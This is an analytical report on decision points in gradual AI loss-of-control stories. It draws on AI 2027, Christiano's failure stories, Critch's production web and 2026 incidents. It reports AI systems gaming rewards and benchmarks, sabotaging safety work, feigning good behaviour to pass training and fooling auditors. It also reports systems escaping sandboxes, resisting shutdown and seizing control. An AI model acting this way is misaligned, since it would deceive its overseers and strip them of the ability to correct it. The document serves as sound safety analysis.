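# Where human choice lies in stories of gradual loss of control to AI

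## What a decision point is, and why gradual stories seem to have none

Loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible future in which people can no longer direct or correct the AI systems and institutions that shape their lives. Some writers describe a takeover with a clear turning point, such as the launch of a dangerous system or an order that somebody should have refused. Others describe a gradual loss, in which companies, governments and ordinary users hand over one task after another and no single step settles the outcome. The gradual accounts leave open who could still have chosen differently, when, and what they would have had to give up.

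### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, has an unusually clear turning point. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By September 2027, OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human, with 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers meant to give it. The company's safety researchers find signs of this. When they add noise to copies of Agent-4, performance on some safety tasks improves, as if the system had been secretly sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also flag thoughts about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the US government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee with the company.

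A committee of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees must decide whether to stop all internal use of Agent-4. AI 2027 does not name the members or give the number from each group. The worried researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests a compromise of more safety training and monitoring, with research continuing at almost full speed.

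The story has two endings from this point. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds a successor to serve its own goals, and in mid-2030 a later AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, catches isolated copies in contradictory lies, and shuts the system down. Two people changing their votes would turn one result into the other.

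### Four conditions

The vote is a decision point because it meets four conditions: there is an identifiable decider, the decider recognises the question, the alternatives are real (OpenBrain can fall back on an older model, Agent-3), and the outcome depends on the answer. This four-part test is this report's own tool for comparing accounts of lost control. It is useful because each condition can fail while the others hold.

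There may be no one to make the decision. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that humanity as a whole has "no defined locus of authority" and that its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people and countless institutions. Everyone might understand the question and prefer the same answer, yet nobody would be in a position to give it. A milder version of this problem affects *AI 2027*, which assumes one dominant American company, OpenBrain. In a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the same group, AI Futures Project, noted that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and so gave OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. A committee inside one of these three companies would decide much less than a committee inside a single dominant one.

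Sometimes the person who could decide does not notice that there is anything to decide. Chin and colleagues describe how, in May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that a generative AI tool had allegedly produced. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval. Some signed without opening the attachments, and none flagged the historical sensitivity, though any of them could probably have raised the alarm easily. The committee vote in *AI 2027* also depends on someone noticing a problem. *AI 2027* considers it "very plausible" that the company would never catch Agent-4's scheming, and without the detection and the leak, the committee would have nothing to decide.

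People often disagree about whether a real alternative exists. In *AI 2027*, opponents of a pause argue that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they regard both as extreme and unlikely. If they were right, the committee would have had only one tolerable option. The slowdown ending describes another, in which the President uses emergency powers to move most of the computing capacity of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50% and keeps it level with DeepCent. Decision-makers can therefore be wrong when they believe they have no choice.

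The fourth condition fails later in the ending where the race continues. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their arms build-up and replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor. Both governments know what they are deciding and could refuse. But the successor inherits the goals of the two misaligned systems, and a refusal would leave those systems in place, so agreeing and refusing lead to the same outcome.

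### Critical junctures

Historical institutionalism, a school of political science that explains institutions through the order of past events, has a related concept called the "critical juncture". *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than before or after. The choice then starts a path-dependent process, which becomes harder to reverse as it goes on. *Power and Convergent Institutional Change* (Traversa, 2026) describes the critical juncture as political science's main concept for large and rapid institutional change.

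"Short" is relative in this definition. A decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the following year. A period can also be critical for one institution and not for its neighbours, so calling a year critical means little without saying for what. A moment can count even if nothing changes, as long as people seriously considered a change and rejected it under high uncertainty. The vote to keep using Agent-4 is an example. It changes nothing on paper, so a historian who looked only for changes would miss it.

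The same article helps explain why gradual accounts seem to contain no such moments. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that when a cause builds up slowly, there may be a tipping point, where the accumulated pressure crosses a threshold and the outcome changes fast. Someone acting just before the threshold might have prevented the change. But the probability of the outcome has been rising steadily all along, so no short period stands out in which a choice had unusual weight. Suppose that fifty separate decisions to rely on AI each raise the chance of losing control by one percentage point. Together they raise it by fifty points, but each contributes equally, so none can be singled out as the decisive one.

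People may still have chosen, even in a gradual story. The article contrasts its own view of institutions with a gradualist one, in which choice points come very regularly and the outcome is the sum of the choices. Applied to AI, the gradualist view would mean that a very large number of people make decisions, and that most of them face a recognisable question and have real alternatives, but each answer matters little. That calls for different remedies than a situation in which people have no options.

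Stories in which everything happens by accumulation also deserve some distrust, because a process that looks leaderless may have depended on someone's decision. Economists illustrate path dependence with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Small accidents tip the balance, and eventually everyone drives on the same side without anyone having decided it. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that, historically, Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried the French standard across much of Europe. *Critical junctures* (Capoccia, 2016) accordingly puts the decisions of important actors at the centre of its definition. The lesson has limits for AI, since no world authority can impose rules on AI development as the authorities in Paris could on its streets. Still, when a gradual account mentions no decider, it is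 worth checking whether it left one out.

### The point of no return

A critical juncture is a period in which choices matter a great deal. The AI literature calls the time when they stop mattering the point of no return. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that this is the date to worry about, the day when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. It may come years before any AI holds political power.

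Kokotajlo gives three examples in which no AI gives an order or seizes a building. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to. In the second, limited AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI only has to be good at persuasion to make public debate so tribal that no government or company will take the risk seriously.

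A point of no return can pass on an ordinary day, without anyone making a decision or recognising that there is one to make. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes in October 2027, but the scenario identifies December as probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. That December, the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier. The killing comes two and a half years later. At least one more candidate for a decision point falls between the vote and the deadline. In November, China offers major concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development, and most of the American public favours negotiating, but the President declines because the United States is winning. The two-ending format draws attention to the committee, but by the scenario's dates, the President's refusal also came early enough to matter.

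The date also depends on who is acting and what they can do. A research group that can only publish papers may lose its influence well before a parliament that can close data centres. Kokotajlo's definition allows for this, since it refers to what a particular group can still do. He also concedes that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. In that case "the day" is a simplification, and it is more useful to ask how much each actor can still change at a given time.

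### Misalignment and loss of control

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than the ones people intended. In *AI 2027*, training causes the misalignment. OpenBrain writes down principles for its systems, but outside a narrow range of checkable cases, its training process cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest, so it rewards both. Chin and colleagues also apply the term "misaligned" to human organisations. If a delivery company pays a bonus for parcels delivered, but counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans its barcode at the address, a driver can earn the bonus and keep the parcels.

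Definitions of loss of control vary. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it narrowly, as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), refers to systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss, where an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Gradual accounts mostly describe passive loss. The usual reasons for it are competitive pressure and strong trust in the decisions of AI systems.

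Chin and colleagues object that writers on the subject rarely establish what control is before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. (Nobody controls the sunrise, however dependable it is.) On their analysis this takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and to revise them
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening
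- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

Control also depends on which person or group we mean and which level of goals we consider, so a company may keep control of its deliveries while its drivers lose control of their working day.

People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. The authors accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. A drawback of their definition is that it covers both an overloaded court and the end of human self-government. The gradual accounts concern the largest case, in which people can no longer direct or correct the AI systems and institutions that shape their future. This description includes institutions because an economy or a state can drift away from what people want even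 if every AI system in it does as its owner asks.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where humanity has lost both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone does not meet this definition. Before that point, people may still hold effective decision rights, have replacements for the systems they rely on, and run institutions that can revise the arrangement. Each of these could still provide a decision point.

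### Gradual accounts from 2019 to 2026

- **2019:** Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a society that optimises what it can measure while influence-seeking AI systems spread through it.
- **2021:** Andrew Critch, also an AI researcher, described a "production web" of automated companies that no longer need people.
- **2023:** Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described people who argue for caution and lose the same argument many times.
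- **2025:** Jan Kulveit and co-authors introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for the erosion of human influence over economy, culture and state.
- **2025:** The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasted decisive AI catastrophes with accumulative ones.
- **September 2025:** Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, listed gradual and sudden loss of control as separate risks.
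- **July 2026:** Chin and colleagues described humanity's loss of control as a build-up of local and often rational delegations.
- **August 2026:** *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticised gradual accounts for neglecting organised resistance.
- **October 2026:** Sienicki and Sienicki set out gradual disempowerment as a route to catastrophe that needs no single decisive incident.

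## Christiano's account: optimizing what can be measured

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that an AI catastrophe would probably look more ordinary than the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. In Part I of his story, society becomes very good at pursuing goals it can measure and gradually loses the ability to pursue any others. In Part II, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy and the state, until many of them fail at once. Both parts assume that nobody has solved "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Christiano did not think this was the most likely future. In the comments on the post, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

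### Why measurable goals win

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would sway him. Either method works without much understanding of politics, because the result is easy to check quickly. It is harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. No early result shows whether the help was any good, so somebody has to understand the question.

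Christiano argues that it is easier to raise people's reported life satisfaction than to help them live good lives, and easier to increase their wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Companies and governments already tend to pursue the more measurable goal in each case. Machine learning widens this gap in difficulty because it can search through far more strategies than people can. At present, people steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects this reasoning to lose influence to reasoning refined by trial and error.

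The commenter Tobias Baumann doubted that AI would make the problem worse, because organisations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have trouble with such goals. He was describing machine learning as he knew it, which mostly tries many things and does more of what works. That description still fits much of AI development. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) credit rapid advances in AI reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

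### One police force, stage by stage

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Christiano expects proxies to stop matching what people want in companies, investment, law enforcement and legislation, but he gives each only a few lines. Policing is the most useful example because it comes up again in Part II. The example below applies Christiano's stages to an invented city.

A city wants its residents to be safe but cannot measure safety directly, so it tracks reported crime, complaints about the police and a survey of how safe people feel. It then assigns an AI system to improve these numbers. At first the numbers and actual safety improve together, because catching burglars reduces both burglary and reports of it.

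After a while, the system finds easier methods. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined it making the crime report form longer so that fewer people finish it. Christiano's own examples are darker and include hiding police failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating or coercing citizens.

People can still repair the proxy at this stage. The police chief shortens the form, adds hospital admissions to the statistics and bars the system from contacting anyone who has complained. This is a decision point in the full sense, because the chief has the authority, can see that the form grew as reports fell, has an alternative, and will get a different result by using it. The repair only takes some staff time and makes the figures look worse. Christiano expects such repairs to work for some time.

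Each repair removes the methods that people can recognise, and the system keeps searching for others. Eventually nobody at city hall can tell whether complaints are falling because policing has improved. The city buys a second AI system to audit the first, but this one is also trained by trial and error to improve a proxy, perhaps public confidence in the police. The chief still has the authority to intervene but can no longer tell when a decision is needed.

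Then a candidate for mayor promises to scrap the arrangement. Her campaign can run into trouble even if no machine is hostile to her. Systems that keep the public's sense of security high will counter a campaign that lowers it, and systems that advise legislators will produce good arguments for leaving things alone. Christiano describes reform at this stage as facing "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". Voters can still choose her, but more and more of their information about the choice comes from the systems she wants to remove.

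National governments have a larger version of the same choice. Christiano writes that some states "may really put on the brakes". Such a government knows what it is deciding and has the power to do it, but it quickly falls behind economically and militarily. It also looks like a failure, because apparent prosperity is one of the things the systems elsewhere are maximising. The public has a vague sense that something is wrong and pushes for badly aimed reforms. Educated opinion is divided because people really are getting richer, and it is hard to show that the purposes AI systems serve are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano doubts that people will agree at any single point that things have gone wrong.

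Two commenters thought society would escape before this. Rohin Shah expected people to use AI to improve human reasoning, which would then keep pace. Carl Shulman thought the middle of the story was unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything else. A third commenter, SoerenMind, replied that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so the plan works only if people can check the solutions. The disagreement is therefore about when repair becomes too complex. If checking a repair stays much easier than inventing one, the police chief remains in charge for much longer.

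### When optimizing a proxy does harm

Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a mathematical version that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In this version, the state of the world is a list of n features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all n, while the proxy depends on a smaller number, k. Resources are limited, so nobody can maximise every feature at once.

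Under these assumptions, maximising the proxy eventually drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible value, because lowering an omitted feature that is above its minimum would free resources for a feature the proxy includes.

Neth's example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), with true utility x + y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true utility of 4.25. A society that started at (3, 3) falls from 6 to 4.25, while one that started at (2, 2) gains slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because it had less beauty to lose.

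Neth concludes from cases like the second one that the theorem alone does not prove that proxies do harm. The theorem supports Christiano's mechanism but not any timetable, because it concerns the long run and gives no speed. The damage also depends on how low the neglected features can go, which suggests that a city could set floors as well as add measures. One such floor is a right to lodge a complaint in person with a human officer. A floor limits the loss even when nobody can measure everything that matters, as long as somebody can verify that the floor holds.

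### Proxy repair in 2026

AI companies already go through the early stages of this story when they train models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, when Anthropic was training a model called Mythos Preview with a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model learned to earn the reward by piling on disclaimers and caveats. It also began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training environments (the simulated tasks a model practises on) and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

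That repair took little effort and worked, but by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as gameable rewards and broken tasks. In some cases the automated monitors had raised a correct alarm, and human reviewers with full authority to decide had dismissed it as false.

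Companies are also starting to automate the repairs. In August 2026 Anthropic reported early success with AI agents that correct alignment failures in other models, but cautioned that the evaluations used to judge the results "are only proxies for real-world misalignment". This corresponds only partly to the step in Christiano's story where repair itself comes to need trial and error, because people still design the evaluations and read the results.

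Phan and colleagues measured the behaviour in nine AI agents from different companies, giving them difficult assignments and planting a way to cheat in most of them. In one, the agent had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, while the image's metadata pointed to a file with the answer. Noticing the metadata was allowed, but trying to read the file counted as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11.2% overall, and Grok 4.7 cheated most, at 77.9%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and cheated less often even after finding one. This fits Christiano's expectation that stronger optimisation widens the gap between the score and the purpose. Claude Opus 5.5's low rate also shows that the gap varies a great deal between developers, so they evidently still have some influence over it.

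### Why influence-seeking systems pass their training

The systems in Part I do pursue their target, though it is a bad one. Part II introduces influence-seeking systems, which behave well because good behaviour gains them influence, and stop when it no longer does. Christiano compares them to corrupt bureaucrats and to companies obsessed with growth. He uses "influence" to mean any control over what happens, and he named control of the military as a central example.

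Training produces such systems by selection. It tries a vast number of policies (ways of behaving), keeps those that score well, and adjusts them further. A policy that understands its situation and seeks influence will score well, because a good score gets a system deployed and trusted. Christiano later gave the example of a capable policy whose only aim is to have many paperclips in the distant future. It can work out that it must first do well in training, so it scores the same as a policy with the intended goal, and training keeps it.

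Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a simple case of an agent behaving correctly for the wrong reason. Researchers rewarded the agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Its training score would not have revealed this mistake. The agent was not seeking influence.

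Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and few would match the intended goal, which suggests that influence-seekers could be common. But training changes policies gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right goal before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to have it. Jan Kulveit suggested in the comments that influence-seeking may take more computation, in which case pressure to save computation would partly suppress it. Overall, Christiano thought influence-seeking behaviour could very plausibly appear by default.

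Influence-seeking behavior is hard to remove once it has appeared. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Christiano calls the checks against this "immune systems", and they work only while the checker understands more than the system being checked. People will lose that advantage as systems become more sophisticated than they are, so they will have to automate the checks. The automated checkers are produced by the same kind of training, which selects for good scores, so they may be influence-seekers too. In the city example, the auditor would benefit from looking reliable for the same reasons as the policing system.

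Tests are also limited even when the checkers are honest. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score on their benchmark proves only that an agent passed up the opportunities to cheat that they had planted, not that it never cheats.

### How good repairs can remove the warnings

For some years, influence-seeking systems mostly make themselves useful, but now and then one fails in public. For example, an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or the policing system starts seizing resources and defending itself when officials discover its bad behaviour and try to shut it down. Christiano expects people to understand the general danger by then. But they cannot tell how large it is, and reducing it may be expensive, so they may do little until a warning shot, a visible but limited failure, persuades them to act.

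Christiano worries that competent people will prevent a clear warning. If engineers and regulators catch every failure while it is small, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". Small failures look like routine faults, so they don't lead anyone to reorganise an economy. The next failure that everyone notices may then be too large to recover from. The people who fixed the small failures each acted correctly, and none of them chose to give up the warning.

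Christiano added a second reason in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a 2023 talk to AI researchers. Suppose that an AI system disables a server to hide an error, and its developers find out and penalise it. Training might teach the system not to do such things, or it might equally teach the system to do them only when nobody will be able to penalise it afterwards. Both lessons fit the data, and Christiano thought it was unclear which one a system would learn. If it learns the second, each correction removes only misbehaviour that people can detect and reverse, and the misbehaviour that remains is on a larger scale.

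The summer of 2026 brought something close to a warning shot. In July, models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also introduced monitoring that alerts its safety teams within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic, which had its own incidents that summer, admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and added tests that directly target the behaviour.

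So people did respond, and gave up weeks to do so. But their responses are the kind that worried Christiano, because they make another visible incident of the same type less likely whether or not they change the underlying motive. A year without visible incidents afterwards would therefore be weak evidence of safety, though this is no argument against responding.

Researchers can produce some warnings on purpose. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked third-party infrastructure and tampered with its own reward. Christiano had predicted in 2023 that laboratories could probably produce compelling demonstrations of the danger if it was real. But he did not expect people to give up language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family.

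### Correlated failure and ignored orders

In Part II, the point of no return comes when society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many AI systems fail at once. After that, influence-seeking systems have a reason to change their behaviour, because they stand to gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from continuing to cooperate.

The collapse probably begins with a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail in response, which worsens the disruption and pushes other systems into conditions unlike those they were trained in, where they fail too. Frightened people make further mistakes. Afterwards, the influence-seeking systems are still running, and people probably cannot get rid of them.

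Before that point, people could make themselves less dependent on machines, but Christiano thinks this would take an explicit, large-scale effort that might be very expensive. Governments and companies could recognise the question and would have the means to act. They would have to pay for human staff and simpler equipment for years to be able to survive an event that might never happen.

There may be no collapse after the point of no return. Police forces, bureaucracies and armies have become so automated that their leaders control them through machinery no one fully understands. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens. The leaders panic and respond forcefully, but their response depends on the same machinery. They know exactly what they are deciding, but their decisions no longer matter. The two governments in *AI 2027* that adopt a misaligned successor in 2029 are in a similar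 position.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned why the systems would fail together. He argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He noted that all the world's leaders could launch coups on the same day, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied with the example of China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power at around the same time without much coordination.

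In a 2023 talk, Christiano developed a similar answer. For each AI system, joining a takeover makes sense only if the others join too. While people are firmly in control, every system behaves well because the others would help stop it if it didn't. A war or other shock can make success look more likely. Some systems then defect, which makes success look more likely still, and others follow. The systems need no prior agreement, but many of them must share the same flaw. Christiano called his conclusions speculative, with a probability in the tens of percent.

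Ngo reread the original post about a year later and lowered his confidence in it. He found it too vague about what the failing systems do and how shocks that society can recover from differ from those it cannot. Christiano establishes that a point of no return could exist, but he gives no sign by which a government could tell that it was getting close, which makes the last chance to act hard to identify.

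### Shulman's objection about armed force

Shulman argued that Christiano's phrasing misleads readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control in these stories. As evidence, he pointed to a *Vox* article that summarised the first scenario as human irrelevance and took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Shulman wrote that every effective army is robotic by the time AI systems take control, so a conflict between them and humanity means military force that people cannot overcome, even if they unite.

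Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that robot armies are important to Part II, that *Vox* had misread it, and that "lots of obvious destruction" had been an understatement. He still thought that failure would come before machines could beat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways to fail. He also defended the quieter tone of Part I, because he believed developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people for a long time, even if those systems had badly wrong goals.

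He also gave a reason that concerns human choice, which is that Part I describes "the last moments where we could have actually done something to avoid doom", and those moments have passed by the time robot armies are killing people. He conceded that the period could be short, with perhaps only about a year between things going badly wrong and a takeover by force. The closing line of Part I, about human values fading as humanity spreads through the stars, had wrongly suggested a much longer decline.

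Shulman replied that readers need to understand both the events that put society on the bad path and where the path leads. His objection also highlights the decision to automate armies, which is easy to miss when the story is told as a gradual one. Ministers approve the programmes, legislatures pay for them and officers accept the equipment, and each of them could insist that people remain able to carry out orders without the machines.

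### The 2021 story, with a more alert society

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) tests whether vigilance would be enough. "Outer" means that the AI systems pursue what their training rewarded, which is making things look good to human judges, so the story needs no hidden influence-seekers. Christiano made alignment harder and society more competent than he expected, and the story still ended worse than he expected.

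AI systems run factories, investment funds and weapons design, and people increasingly judge them by results. Early on, some of them fail embarrassingly. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones corrupt the communications that would have revealed the loss of a city, then let the enemy take it. People respond sensibly each time, penalising any result that later turns out to be fraudulent, auditing the auditors and adding more cameras. When drones begin to threaten cities, new regulations make attacks traceable and the danger recedes, although nobody understands how the regulations work.

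Midway through the story, people compare their situation to riding a train moving too fast to jump off. They still understand enough to shut down the new factories while experts investigate, but a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. An agreement between the powers would avoid that problem. This is the clearest decision point in the story, but the characters never make such an agreement. When a reader asked whether AI negotiators could have arranged one at this stage, Christiano answered that he did not think it infeasible, and that it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure.

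Their later choices have less effect. Watchdog systems warn of dangerous developments, and for a time people make real changes in response. But a system trained to find frightening stories can always find one, and people gradually lose the ability to tell true alarms from false ones. In the end, machines disable the sensors and replace the incoming data with permanent good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, so this account, like Shulman's, involves armed force. Experts are not surprised, and they cannot name a single event they should have prevented.

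In the 2019 story, society reforms too little and its reforms are badly aimed. In the 2021 story it reforms constantly and well, but each new safeguard has to optimise something that people can already measure. Only human thought extends what they can measure, and it is too slow for an economy that changes every month. (Christiano blames the outcome on the goals of the individual systems, whereas Critch stresses how the systems interact.) On this account, the speed of the transition matters more than how alert people are. In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to unrecognisable in about three years. Christiano himself guessed between three and thirty, and he thought a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

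He also doubted that any real society would be so competent and unified. He thought events would likely be messier, with AI systems committing fraud and theft on a large scale and the means of correcting them breaking down much earlier. Such a society would get plenty of warnings, but it would be losing the institutions it needs to act on them.

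## Critch's account: an economy of automated companies

In Christiano's 2021 story, an agreement between the great powers was the clearest chance to avoid disaster, but nobody made one. Critch (2021) centers his account on missing agreements of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. ("Multipolar" refers to a future with many powerful actors instead of one.) In his main story, automated companies form a trading network that Critch calls the production web. The companies stop needing people and eventually use up the resources people live on, though no single company or AI system causes this outcome.

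### How the production web forms

The story starts with competing technology companies selling "management assistant" software, which analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work, including handling some conflicts between staff. The software spreads to almost every industry, and in some companies it replaces the chief executive. Firms that automate little begin to fall behind, which puts pressure on everyone else to automate more.

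A managing director deciding whether to buy the software understands the question and has the authority to refuse. But refusing may ruin her company, and it barely affects the wider economy because her competitors buy the software anyway.

Heavily automated companies negotiate faster, so they do more and more of their business with each other. A small economy forms among firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything given the materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms can operate without outside input. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

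The companies then switch to purely digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow for them. Regulators can see that goods are plentiful and cheap, but they no longer have records that explain why. Critch loosely describes each company's objective as maximising production in its sector. Its actual objective is encoded in a large, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices in the software's early days.

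The companies still have human boards, whose members are worried and overwhelmed and can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. A board might still have the legal power to dismiss its automated chief executive, but it has no way of knowing whether it should. The courts are little help, because antitrust policy is guided by consumer welfare and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

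Eventually people become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere, well defended, and necessary for meeting basic needs, so nobody can stop the companies, which no longer have a reason to appease people. They gradually deplete or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which machines don't need, until humans die out.

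### The same ending with a different cast

Critch then retells the story as version 1b, in which the first product is a coding assistant, so companies automate their engineers before their managers. One of the automated companies later develops the management software, and the story ends the same way.

In version 1c, human institutions resist more. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions. Regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Countries with stricter rules either loosen them or lose importance. When people later ask officials to shut the web down, governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.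 They don't start one, and the story ends the same way as the earlier versions.

Version 1c has better candidates for a decision point than the original. When a government relaxes its reporting rules, we can identify who made the decision, and that government has been receiving information about what the companies do. Early on, it would lose investment and growth by keeping the rules. Later, it could regain control only by fighting part of its own population.

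In a much faster version, 1d, factories begin to cover the planet after a little over a year. Its main actors are decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that make deals and payments without human managers. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and they give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise press for regulation. Some officials worry, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the change looks like a benefit.

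These variants illustrate Critch's claim but do not test it, because all four assume that more automated companies beat less automated ones. He changes the order of events and the quality of regulation, but not that assumption. If it is wrong, none of the four stories holds. One commenter who admired the post made a related objection, that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. The variants do show that a forecaster could predict the ending without knowing which jobs machines will take first.

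### A walk to a restaurant

Critch calls what the versions share a "robust agent-agnostic process", a process that tends to reach the same end whichever actors carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route, and who is at the front can change along the way.

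Critch points out that if you want one member of the group to eat somewhere else, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to change its plans than to persuade that person to leave. Similarly, he thinks shutting down or aligning one company's AI system might be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate. Dealing with only one system would not be enough anyway.

He explains the robustness by a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course. A thermostat, for example, brings a room back to the set temperature whichever window someone opens. In the production web, competition makes the corrections. If a company keeps its human managers, it becomes slower and more expensive, and its customers move to a company that has automated. Closing down one automated firm has a similar result, because another firm takes over its orders. In both cases,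 the same step still happens at a different company.

Critch warns against treating such processes as agents with wishes, and he doesn't think they are all harmful. Some organisations run dangerous technology safely by relying on routines that keep working when the staff change. He also supports a proposal to have regulators compete in a market to find solutions to AI risks, which he sees as an attempt to create a protective process of the same kind.

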